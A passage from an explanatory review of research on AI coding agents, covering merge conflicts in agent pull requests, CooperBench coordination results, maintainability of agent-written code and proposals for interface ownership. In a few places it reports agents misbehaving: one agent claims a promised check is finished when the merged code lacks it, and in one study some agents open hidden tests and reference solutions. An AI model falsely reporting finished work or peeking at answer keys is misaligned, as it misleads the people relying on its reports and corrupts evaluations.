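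There is some evidence that the method works. Ghimire and Damian summarise a study by Cai and colleagues, who collected 7,310 rules for AI coding tools and surveyed 99 practitioners. Developers said they changed rules mainly to correct an AI system's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. The researchers found that code affected by 160 rule updates followed the rules more often afterwards. But developers may also have been watching more closely for those mistakes, and the result doesn't show whether agents made fewer mistakes of other kinds. Somebody also has to ask for the new rule, since the agents in Mehtiyev's study worked around an outdated instruction without correcting it.

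A rule prevents more mistakes if it comes with a reason. "Do not copy the loan record" prevents only one mistake. If Ruth adds that staff change due dates while readers are online, an agent may also realise that it shouldn't send reminders based on last night's data. But Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 22,854 popular repositories in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reason. Later developers can't easily tell whether an unexplained rule still applies, and context files keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions. Moving the details into linked documents may not help. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) warns that agents can ignore a link with no explanation.

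Turning corrections into rules helps least with plans and unfinished work. If Ruth intends to change the renewal function next week, there is no convention for an agent to break and no correction to learn from. She could put her plan in the context file, but the line would be wrong after a few days.

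## Changes that collide when they are combined

If nobody else knows about Ruth's unfinished work, the first sign of trouble may come when she and a colleague merge their changes. Git detects some clashes, but it combines other clashing changes without warning, and the program then does something that neither author intended.

### What Git compares

Suppose Ruth and Karel's agent both start from Monday's version of the library's code, and each edits a separate copy. Git combines the copies with a three-way merge, which compares each of them with Monday's version, the base. Where only one copy differs from the base, Git keeps that edit. Where both copies changed the same lines in different ways, Git stops and asks somebody to choose. This is a textual conflict:

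```python
RENEWAL_DAYS = 21    # base
RENEWAL_DAYS = 28    # Ruth's copy
RENEWAL_DAYS = 14    # the agent's copy
```

In a semantic conflict, the two changes merge without a warning but clash in behaviour. Suppose the base has a bug that renews books for 20 days instead of 21. Ruth and the agent both notice, and each fixes it in a different file:

```python
# renewals.py
def renew(loan):
    return loan.due + days(20)    # Ruth changes 20 to 21

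# page.py
def show(loan):
    print(renew(loan))            # the agent adds days(1) to the result
```

For a book due on 1 March, either fix alone makes the page show the correct date, 22 March. Git keeps both fixes, so the page shows 23 March. *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects* (Shen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which two branches each add the same missing 1 in different places.

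Teams have three main automatic checks for such clashes:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Merging with Git | Different edits to the same lines, or one side deleting a file that the other edited | Clashes between edits in different places |
| Compiling the merged code | A call to a function that the other change renamed or gave a new argument | Code that compiles but gives a wrong result |
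| Testing the merged code | A wrong result that some test covers | Behaviour that no test covers |

Compiling and testing help only if the team does them on the combined code. The agent's test checks that the page shows 22 March, and it passes on the agent's own copy. After the merge it fails, but only if it calls Ruth's real function. Programmers often use a stand-in that returns a fixed date, and if that date were 21 March, the test would still pass.

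Git can also report a false conflict when the two sides edit neighbouring lines rather than the same ones. Shen and colleagues found this in 65 of the 385 textual conflicts they sampled. A merge without conflicts can still lose work, as in a trial from *CooperBench* (2026) where one agent's additions were missing from the result.

### Replaying agents' pull requests

Git doesn't keep the conflicted version after developers resolve a conflict and merge the change, so researchers recreate merges to see which ones fail. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, did this for pull requests from the AIDev dataset that were still open or had closed without a merge. They fetched the last commit of each pull request, merged it into the target branch (usually the project's main version) on their own computers, and recorded any conflicts Git reported. For closed pull requests, they used the target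 branch as it was when the pull request closed.

The replay worked for 107,026 of 142,652 pull requests, and 29,609 of those replayed (27.67%) had textual conflicts. The median conflict involved two files. A few very large conflicts raised the average to 540 conflicting lines.

The share of all agent pull requests that conflict is probably lower than 27.67%, because the sample leaves out merged ones, which make up about 85% of AIDev. Many of those had little time to develop conflicts, while an abandoned pull request can stay open for months as the target branch changes. In the curated subset, Russo found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes.

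The agents' conflict rates ranged from about 15% for Copilot to 32% for Codex, with Cursor at about 20%, Devin at 23% and Claude Code at 26%. Codex produced 69% of the replayed pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects that one product. Ogenrwot and Businge did not adjust the comparison for the size of the changes, how long they stayed open, or which projects received them.

Larger changes conflicted more often, but the rate levelled off among medium-sized changes. Among the smallest changes, with a median of 2 lines added or deleted, 9.9% conflicted. The rate was nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines and 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines, then fell slightly for the largest changes. Teams often split large changes to make merging easier. These figures suggest that very small changes are safer, but give little reason to expect fewer conflicts from splitting a 180-line change into two of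 90 lines.

### The agent or the repository

Agents work on different projects, so a high conflict rate may reflect the project more than the agent. Russo used a multilevel model to separate variation between repositories from variation within them. If one repository closes its pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours and another after 20, 40 and 80, most of the variation is between the two repositories.

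Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to close was between repositories, even after accounting for the change, the agent and visible features of the project, such as its popularity and language. For waits of several hours, the typical wait in a repository one standard deviation slower than average was about 2.8 times as long as in an average repository for agents, and 2.2 times as long for people.

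For textual conflicts, using the replays by Ogenrwot and Businge, the share of variation between repositories was only 0.18, so most of the variation was among pull requests in the same repository. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for waiting time because it comes from a different kind of model. The data are also poorly suited to ranking agents. In 285 of the 392 repositories in one of Russo's main analyses, only one of the five agents had opened pull requests, which makes it hard to tell the agent's influence from the project's.

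A fast-moving target branch could plausibly cause conflicts, since any commit that lands while a pull request waits might clash with it. Russo tested whether the branch's pace explained waiting times, but not whether it explained conflicts. The number of commits that landed while each pull request was open accounted for about a fifth of the variation between repositories, but this measure is circular because more commits land the longer a pull request waits. When Russo instead counted commits over a fixed seven days, that count, together with the project's policy on agents, its context files and the launcher's role, accounted for only 1.5%. Pull requests that arrived when the branch was moving fast closed sooner, perhaps because busy projects have more people to handle them.

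### Agents working at the same time

A pull request can conflict with anything on the target branch, including a person's work. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) looked specifically at pairs of agents' pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. They found that 79.4% of the pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. These overlaps occurred in 40.2% of the repositories. In 99.5% of the pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as two sessions of Codex.

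The ten busiest repositories accounted for 91.4% of the pairs, so the researchers took only one pair from each repository in each of two groups. They chose 625 pairs from the same product and 122 from different products, one for each repository that had any such pair, which made 747 in total. They could replay 716 of them:

| Pair | Replayed | Textual conflicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% |
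| Different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% |

The second rate suggests that agents from different companies conflict more often, but the same researchers later withdrew that interpretation. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. Conflicts occurred in 17 of the same-product pairs and 26 of the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Russo also found nearly equal conflict rates in repositories with several agent products (30.8%) and with one (31.2%).

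Source code made up 84.4% of the 1,646 conflicted files. Only 3.9% were lists of the outside packages a project uses, although programmers often expect these lists to cause most conflicts. A few pairs with many conflicted files can skew these percentages. Among conflicting pairs, 66.5% involved source code and 19.2% involved a package list.

Roughly 42% of the conflicts were structural, meaning they involved a whole file. In 26.8% of all conflicts, one side had edited a file that the other had deleted. In another 15.1%, both sides had created a file with the same name but different contents, as would happen if two agents each wrote their own `dates.py` for the library. Some of these pairs of changes may have been alternative attempts at the same task that nobody meant to merge together.

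Xu and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they checked only for textual conflicts. A pair that merges cleanly may still fail to compile or give wrong results. If 5% of the clean same-product pairs failed in this way, the total for that group would rise from 19.8% to about 23.8%. Checking pairs also misses any failure that occurs only when three changes are combined. The 27.67% from Ogenrwot and Businge is also a lower bound for the pull requests they replayed, because they didn't compile or test the merged code either.

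The number of collisions between two agents could still be lower than these rates suggest. Subramanian and colleagues found that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs (47.3%), the two pull requests changed none of the same files. This can happen when the branches started at different times. Suppose one agent starts a branch on Monday and edits the loan records. Ruth merges her own edits to the same records on Wednesday, and a second agent starts a branch on Thursday and edits only the web page. The second agent's branch contains Ruth's edits, so merging the two agents' branches produces a conflict between her edits and the first agent's, even though the second agent never edited the loan records.

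To test this explanation, the researchers tried to move both changes in each of the 79 pairs to a common starting point. They succeeded for 48 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. The other 31 attempts failed for technical reasons. Somebody still has to resolve a conflict like the one with Ruth's edits, but better communication between the two agents wouldn't have prevented it.

Overlap in edited files is also rare in the wider data. Of 577,045 pairs that were open at the same time, 7.38% had an edited file in common, and about a third of those overlapped only in files such as documentation or settings.

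### What it costs to look for collisions

Testing a merge for textual conflicts is fast. In the logs that Subramanian and colleagues examined, replaying a merge took a median of 0.02 seconds. At that speed, a team with 100 open pull requests could check all 4,950 pairs in under two minutes. The researchers therefore recommend checking every pair where possible, even though they built a model to predict which pairs would conflict.

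Semantic conflicts take far longer to find. If a project's tests take 20 minutes, running them on all 45 pairs among ten pull requests would take 15 hours on one machine. Some teams instead test each change against the latest main version just before merging it. This needs far fewer runs, but the team finds a conflict only after both authors have finished.

A team could also prevent overlaps by making agents take turns. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this using the histories of 97 repositories. Running the pull requests one after another removed every file overlap but lengthened the total time by a median of 167%. A scheduler that delayed only the changes it predicted would overlap removed a median of 92% of the overlaps and added 65% to the time. Most file overlaps don't produce a conflict, so much of this waiting would be unnecessary.

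### Whether people's changes collide as often

Concurrent work caused problems long before coding agents. In *ConE*, Maddila, Nagappan and colleagues (2021) found that in six large Microsoft repositories, files edited in several open pull requests at once were more likely to introduce bugs. They built a tool that warned developers about the overlaps most likely to matter. It examined 26,000 pull requests and gave 775 warnings, of which developers rated 554 as useful. Developers valued warnings about duplicated work and possible semantic conflicts, as well as textual ones.

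Shen and colleagues found textual conflicts in 15,886 of 117,218 human merges (13.6%) from 208 Java projects. *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality* (Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) reports a rate of almost one in five across 143 open-source projects. Both rates are lower than the 27.67% for agents, but they cover merges that developers completed, while the agent rate covers pull requests that nobody had merged, which could explain the entire difference.

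A fair comparison would replay human and agent pull requests of the same age and size from the same projects. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to add human pull requests to their dataset. Russo compared people with agents on other outcomes but had to leave out conflicts because the replay couldn't be reconstructed for past human pull requests. For now, there is no good evidence that agents' changes conflict more often than people's.

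Even less is known about semantic conflicts. Shen and colleagues found only 79 merges that failed to compile and 33 that failed a test. They could look for these only where Git had merged the text cleanly and both original versions worked, and they could detect test failures only where the tests covered the affected behaviour. The merges also come from finished project histories, where developers may already have removed many clashes. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) suspect the same of the reviewed pull requests they studied in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*.

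Semantic conflicts take a different kind of work to fix than textual ones. Developers resolved 206 of the 320 genuine textual conflicts in Shen's sample by keeping only one side's edits. For most of the conflicts that appeared only when the code was compiled or tested, they kept both sides' edits and wrote more to make them work together. An agent that resolves conflicts by picking a side could therefore handle many textual conflicts but few semantic ones.

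### Building on an agent's earlier work

Changes can also collide when they are made months apart. A colleague's change in April may fail because of an assumption in an agent's change from March, and the colleague may be another session of the same agent.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents find it harder to build on code written by agents than on code written by humans. The method, CodeThread, starts with a benchmark task and deletes the bodies of some functions in the project. An agent rewrites them, and the researchers keep only rewrites that pass the existing tests without solving the task. An agent then attempts the task twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the original human code.

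The study ran four models on four benchmarks, which gave 16 comparisons. Agents solved fewer tasks on agent-written code in 12 of them, more in three, and the same number in one. The largest drop in success rate was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent made only one attempt per task on each version of the code, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

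Standard measures of complexity did not explain the drop. It was more closely associated with changes the agent had made to how the code checks its input or handles errors. For example, the human version might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently continues with an empty one. Among next tasks that succeeded on only one of the two versions, such changes were associated with 1.83 times the odds that the successful version was the human one. But when an AI judge examined individual failures, it traced only about a fifth of them to these changes.

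Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents over longer sequences with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task both from code containing the developers' earlier changes and from code containing their own. Their success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points (33.6% versus 19.6%).

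Most of this gap came from behaviour that was already wrong when the new task began:

| State of the agent's earlier code | Later tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Here, success means that the tests for the new task and all earlier ones pass. This definition partly explains the 1.9%, because an agent had to repair old failures that nobody had asked it to fix. But the old failures also made the new work harder. Agents starting from this code solved 7.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks, even when the earlier tests didn't count.

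"Already failed" often means the agent had never completed the previous task. In 28% of these cases, it had produced no valid change. The agents also couldn't see the tests used to judge them. The gap might be smaller in practice, because a real team would probably notice a missing feature before building the next one on it, and could run its own tests after every change.

Existing failures explain most of the deficit in SWE-Maintain, but they can't explain the drops in CodeThread, where all the inherited code passed the existing tests. The two results can be partly reconciled. In SWE-Maintain, the estimated effect of inherited code that passed ranged from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better on new tasks, so a small penalty is possible. Its projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of code, whereas the largest drop in CodeThread came from a benchmark with longer changes across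 several files.

In one of Pan's examples, code that passed its tests caused failures later. The task was to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which had dropped the older name `xrange`. The human developer defined that name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the function the task used. Both versions passed the tests. Later commits from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere in the file, and when they were replayed on the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed. Developers working on the agent's version would probably have noticed that the name was missing, but the replayed commits came from people who could rely on the human developer's definition.

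## Interfaces that no agent owns

Agents working on the same task at the same time can ask each other what assumptions their code depends on, whereas a developer who builds on old code often can't ask its author. In several experiments, though, agents exchanged many messages and still wrote parts that did not fit together.

### A cent lost between two agents

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, had teams of agents write a program that calculates invoices in eight steps. Each agent received full instructions for its own steps and the name of the function the team had to deliver, but not the other agents' instructions. Agents could message each other and use shared files. Hidden tests compared the program's output with the right answers, and a run succeeded only if every test passed.

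Teams of two agents, each handling four steps, succeeded in nine of ten runs, and so did teams of four, each handling two steps. Teams of eight, each handling one step, failed all ten. Every failure was at the boundary between step 7, which computes the tax, and step 8, which formats the invoice. The agents had not agreed whether to round at each step or only once at the end.

The choice can change the result by a cent. Suppose some goods cost $20.90, the customer gets a 4% discount, and the tax is 20%:

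| Amount | Rounding once, at the end | Rounding at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Price after discount | $20.064 | $20.06 |
| Tax | $4.0128 | $4.01 |
| Total | $24.0768, rounded to $24.08 | $24.07 |

One agent's rounding is enough to cause the error. If only the tax agent rounds, the total is $20.064 + $4.01 = $24.074, which the last step rounds to $24.07. The program runs normally, and either answer would look right on an invoice.

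The full specification settled when to round. The instructions for step 7 required the agent to pass the tax on unrounded, and those for step 8 required it to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and had both instructions. In the teams of eight, different agents wrote the two steps, and each had only half of the rule. These teams discussed rounding in all ten runs and sent more messages than the teams of four, but never agreed.

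Ten runs is a small sample, but a drop from nine successes to none is too large to plausibly be chance. However, the result covers only one artificial task and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving each agent a single step doesn't always cause failure. On a different chain of sixteen billing steps, teams of sixteen agents succeeded in all 20 runs in which they could choose how to coordinate. In the invoice task, the problem was that one decision affected two steps, and the researchers had divided the information about it between two agents.

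Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface needs an owner. Their experiment doesn't separate ownership from information, though, because the agent that owned both steps also had both instructions. Teams of eight might have succeeded without an owner if both agents had received both halves of the rule, but the researchers did not test this.

### Messages, files and a coordinator in name only

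A small part of the study's 1,902 runs used the invoice task. Most of the others used two shorter tasks. In one, the researchers split the specification of a single function into four parts and gave them to different agents, which had to combine their information. The other was a chain of four steps. The researchers varied team size, the rules about shared files, and whether one agent's prompt named it the coordinator.

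The number of messages grew almost with the square of the team's size, as expected from Brooks's count of pairs. In one set of runs on the pooling task, teams of two sent 6.1 messages on average, teams of four sent 28.5, and teams of eight sent 71.3. Much of this growth came from agents contacting one another for the first time. On average, an agent sent each colleague about three messages in teams of two, but only 1.27 in teams of eight. A team of eight had only four parts of the specification to share out, and the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

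On the sixteen-step chain, the number of messages stopped growing with team size. Teams of eight sent 47.0 messages and teams of sixteen sent 46.8, because the larger teams more often addressed everyone at once. A manager who plans for messages between all 120 pairs in a team of sixteen would therefore greatly overestimate these teams' traffic.

Agents can write something once in a shared file instead of repeating it in messages to each colleague. When teams of eight had to coordinate through files on the pooling task, they generated about 42% fewer tokens, the units of text AI companies usually charge for. On the four-step chain, the same rule increased the number of tokens by about 10%, because those agents were already passing their work through files.

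Naming a coordinator did not reliably improve success. Messages did not concentrate around the named agent, even in a version of the pooling task where someone had to settle a contradiction because one agent's instructions allowed an order with a quantity of zero and another's did not. The coordinator was given no extra information and no control over the other agents' work, so this result is weak evidence about coordinators that have either.

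Agents in the main runs could open the hidden tests and reference solutions, and some did, which could have skewed these findings. Destefanis and Aste repeated important conditions in 244 runs with decoys in place of those files. The findings about files and coordinators held. With contradictory rules, about three quarters of the runs succeeded whether or not the team had a named coordinator. The rerun did not include the invoice task, but access to the answers would more likely have prevented ten failures than caused them.

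The amount of coordination also varied a lot between batches of identical runs. One team arrangement averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other. A developer who tries an arrangement once therefore learns little about how it usually behaves.

### Two features built side by side

The invoice task tests whether agents can settle one hidden detail. *CooperBench*, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford University and the software company SAP published in January 2026, tests coordination on a wider range of problems. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and add one feature apiece. The features involve overlapping or interdependent code, but they are compatible, and the researchers wrote a combined solution to prove it.

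The agents work in separate copies of the code and can message each other, but they can't see each other's edits. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features and must pass the same tests.

Pairs of the best models succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half the rate of a single agent doing the same work. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone (48%) and 183 in pairs (28%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone (47%) and 168 in pairs (26%).

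Larger teams did worse still. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also added a feature, part of this drop may have occurred because more features had to work. If features succeeded independently, a success rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 83% for each, which gives 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed rates were lower, so coordination probably also became harder.

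The *CooperBench* paper presented at a conference in October 2026 also reports that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone, so the difficulty of the coding can't fully explain the gap. Splitting the work doesn't make the tasks impossible, since pairs of human developers working under the same restrictions on coordination solved 9 out of 10 tasks, while agents solved 3 out of 10.

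### Agreeing where to edit but not what to write

Messages reduced textual conflicts in *CooperBench* for most models, but they did not raise the success rate. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Pairs that began with a plan had textual conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more file names and line numbers. This communication helped agents avoid conflicting edits, but it didn't ensure that they agreed on what the code should do.

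For example, the template library Jinja has a filter that groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" are separate groups. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same function definition, so the agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit.

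The first agent correctly set `case_sensitive` to `False` by default. The second added the same option to its own copy to avoid a textual conflict, but reported the default as `True`. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed. The researchers think a single message giving the exact default could have prevented this.

The benchmark's method of merging code also affects how useful the agents' messages appear. It tries an ordinary merge first. If that doesn't produce working code, it tries keeping both sides' edits, and then has a small language model resolve the conflict. With only the ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. With all three methods, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. A team that uses only Git's ordinary merge would therefore benefit somewhat from messages, but mostly by avoiding conflicts that simple tools could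 resolve later.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent was told where its partner would add code, but worked as if that code would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised a check and reported that it was finished, but the merged code did not contain it |
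| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer |

These categories involve judgement, and 50 attempts are too few to give precise percentages. But in about three quarters of them, the main problem was that an agent explained its plan and its partner didn't account for it, or that an agent made a promise and didn't keep it. More messages of the same kind would probably not have helped.

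Agents working in separate copies of the code also can't check each other's claims. The researchers suggest that agents send details a partner can compare with its own work, such as a function's exact definition, and check the combined code before calling it safe. In the Jinja case, the definition would have included the default value.

### Newer models and a lead with a job

These results came from models of 2025, and newer ones have narrowed the gap. The benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), reports results from May 2026 for GPT-5.5:

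| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents sharing changes through Git | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| A lead and a second agent | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

With GPT-5, pairs trailed a single agent by about 20 percentage points. With GPT-5.5, they trailed by only 5, but the setup had also changed to let the agents fetch each other's changes through Git. This access caused a new kind of failure, in which both agents submitted identical code. It happened in 32% of pairs, typically because the agents had copied from each other until only one of the two features was left.

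The lead did better because it had a specific job. After the second agent finished its feature, the lead combined that feature with its own and reran the tests, which took about two more minutes. Destefanis and Aste's coordinators had no such duty, which may be why naming a coordinator made no difference. The lead's role can't explain all of the improvement, because these teams also had a shared task list and place for notes. In a test on about 50 pairs, removing the task list reduced successes from 31 of 50 to 20 of 48, and removing the notes reduced them to 15 of 46.

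The advantage over a single agent is also modest. Three days later, CooperBench (2026) published a comparison of 50 pairs in which teams with a lead succeeded on 58% and a single agent on 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs as broken. Its system, which lets agents create working rules and then enforces them, succeeded on 371 of the remaining 469 (79.1%). That rate isn't comparable with the earlier ones, which included the broken pairs. On 47 pairs that allowed a direct comparison with the same model, two agents completed 28 and a single agent completed 26. Two agents can therefore do about as well as one on these tasks when they have enough support.

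An agent that codes better does not necessarily cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight models from 2025 on a task outside programming. Ten copies of a model needed information from one another, and sharing it carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the output possible with perfect cooperation, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When a program answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its copies could mostly request and use information but often didn't share it. Eight models are too few to rule out a link between ability and cooperation, but the comparison shows that a more capable model can cooperate less.

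### Separate files and a merge order

One way to reduce the need for agreement is to plan the work before agents start. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a planner that receives a list of tasks, with the files each will change and the interfaces each relies on. The planner puts tasks that change the same file into separate batches, so they don't run at the same time. It also schedules each interface change to merge before any code that uses that interface.

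Muku tested the planner on the NP-Bench benchmark. In one test, an agent renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to whole cents. Another agent, working in a separate copy of the code, wrote code to add up the invoices. Their changes merged without a textual conflict, but the total was wrong unless the second agent had used the new field.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 15 runs without coordination and all 15 when the second agent received a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. It succeeded in all 15 with the planner. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 3 of 5 runs with the planner and in none without it.

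This is good evidence that agents can adapt to a changed interface when they know exactly what has changed. It is weaker evidence for scheduling, because the planner also gave the second agent the new field and an instruction to use it, and the vague warning included neither. Muku acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the benefit of an early message from that of a detailed one, and proposes testing a warning that is detailed but late.

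The plan also depends on someone knowing the interfaces in advance. Muku entered the files and interfaces by hand and left finding them automatically to future work. Separate files would not have prevented the rounding error either, since each agent in the invoice task already had its own file. The planner would have helped only if its instructions had also included the rounding rule.

### Declaring a change before making it

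A plan made at the start can't foresee every edit. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) proposes that each agent declare its intended changes before writing code and update the declaration as it learns more. The declaration lists the code the agent will change, the code it might change, and anything its work depends on. A program that uses fixed rules instead of a language model compares the declarations of all active agents, lets compatible work go ahead, and makes conflicting work wait.

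If an agent is unsure whether it will change some code, that code stays available to others. If the agent later tries to edit it, the program checks again and either allows or blocks the edit. The agent can therefore plan for unexpected edits without reserving large parts of the repository.

The system also tracks dependencies. Suppose Karel's agent declares that the renewal page depends on Ruth's function. When Ruth declares that the function may return no date, the system marks the page as outdated, and the agent has to revise its work before the system accepts it. Readers might then never see the blank space on the page. But this works only if Ruth also uses the system and somebody has declared the dependency.

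Nikolaev tried the system on six pairs of tasks from *CooperBench*. Before work began, the strict version reserved everything an agent might need. The flexible version started by reserving only the code an agent definitely planned to change, and reserved the rest only when the agent tried to edit it.

| Arrangement | Pairs that succeeded | Pairs that had to take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working in parallel without controls | 2 of 6 | 0 |
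| Strict version | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Flexible version | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| Agents always taking turns, without the system | 4 of 6 | 6 |

The strict version succeeded every time, but it never let the agents work in parallel. Agents that took turns without the system succeeded four times. A difference of two pairs could easily be chance, so we can't tell from this trial whether the declarations helped. Nikolaev presents the trial only as a check that the mechanism works, and plans a larger test with 30 pairs.

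### Giving each interface an owner

An agent responsible for both sides of an interface can settle questions that a schedule or declaration doesn't answer. In the invoice task, the owner could give both agents a worked example, such as the $20.90 purchase that must come to $24.08, and run it through their combined code. The owner wouldn't have to write either step, but would need to know the instructions for both.

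Some indirect evidence supports this approach. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of organising agents to build ten web applications. In one arrangement, each agent owned a whole feature, from the stored data to the page that displayed it. In another, agents specialised in either the server code or the web pages, so most features had an interface between two agents.

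After three rounds of feedback, the teams that divided the work by feature had higher average scores with all three models that completed the full set of projects:

| Model | Each agent owns a feature | Agents specialise by layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 71.3 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 83.9 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.4 | 77.2 |

The difference was largest for a system that tracks a company's equipment, where feature owners scored 82.4 and layer specialists scored 57.2. A single operation in that system had to change stored data, keep business units' records separate, and add a log entry.

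Giving features owners doesn't remove the interfaces between them. About 11% of the study's 1,440 check failures happened because something the check depended on was broken. In one run, a single fault made 14 later checks impossible. An agent could build a working chat page and get no credit for it because another agent's login code didn't work.

Other arrangements did slightly better overall. Teams that wrote tests before coding and teams whose agents swapped roles between rounds had the highest average scores. The rotating teams' scores suggest that an interface doesn't always need the same owner throughout a project. But most combinations of project and arrangement had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

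Du and colleagues' system, Relic, can keep a responsibility in place when agents change. If changes to interfaces keep causing trouble, the agents can adopt a rule that a reviewer must compare each such change with a written specification and current test results. Relic then assigns this duty to whoever holds the reviewer's role and can hold up a change that lacks the required evidence.

Du and colleagues tested whether inherited rules help new agents working on new products. Agents without the rules scored 25.4% on tests of how their programs behaved. Those that could read the rules scored 34.6%, and those whose software also enforced them scored 41.2%. The rules covered much more than interfaces, so these scores don't show how much interface review alone contributed.

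Judged by the invoice task, the three remedies need different information:

| Remedy | What somebody has to supply | Whether it would settle the rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Separate files and a merge order | The files and interfaces involved in each task | No, unless the plan includes the rounding rule |
| Declared changes | An accurate list of changes and dependencies | Only if an agent declares how it rounds |
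| One owner for the interface | Somebody who has the instructions for both steps | Probably, but Destefanis and Aste did not test this with eight agents |

The remedies can also be combined. An owner could decide the rounding rule, and a planner could pass it to both agents. But an owner with too many interfaces becomes a bottleneck, and one mistake can spoil everybody's work. CooperBench found that 87% of the failures it examined in teams with a lead involved combined code too broken for the tests to run.

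### When another agent stops helping

The simplest way to avoid an interface between agents is to give the work to fewer of them. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when using fewer agents is better. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, holding the total computing budget equal. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

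The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. The best result was an 80.8% improvement over a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts. The worst was a 70.0% decline on planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones. A team with a fixed budget has to use some of it for messages, and each agent gets a smaller share for its own work. Messages also leave out some of what a single agent would remember.

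Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This makes sense because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while a team still has to spend effort on coordination. But the threshold is only a rough guide. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the statistical evidence for it doesn't hold after a correction for related measurements, and that Kim and colleagues offer it as a practical rule, not a universal law.

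The results for GPT-5.5 on *CooperBench* fit the rule only partly. A single agent succeeded on 56% of tasks, which is above the threshold. A pair of equals did worse, but a team with a lead did better. The team's result doesn't directly contradict the rule, because *CooperBench* did not give teams and single agents the same total budget. A company willing to pay for more computing may still gain from a second agent even when a single agent scores above the threshold.

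By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams in which a central agent checked the work. This supports having one agent combine and test the parts, but that agent can only catch a mistake if it has the information to recognise it. A lead agent that has never seen the rounding rule could approve an invoice for $24.07.

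### From teams of agents to mixed teams

None of these experiments had a person and an agent share the work as partners, so their failure rates can't be applied directly to mixed teams. They also used tasks chosen to make coordination necessary. In *CooperBench*, the researchers' own solutions for the two features conflicted in 77.3% of tasks, but on GitHub, pull requests that two agents have open at the same time in one repository rarely change the same file. The benchmark's features were also small, averaging 52 changed lines, whereas people on real projects have months to learn one another's habits.

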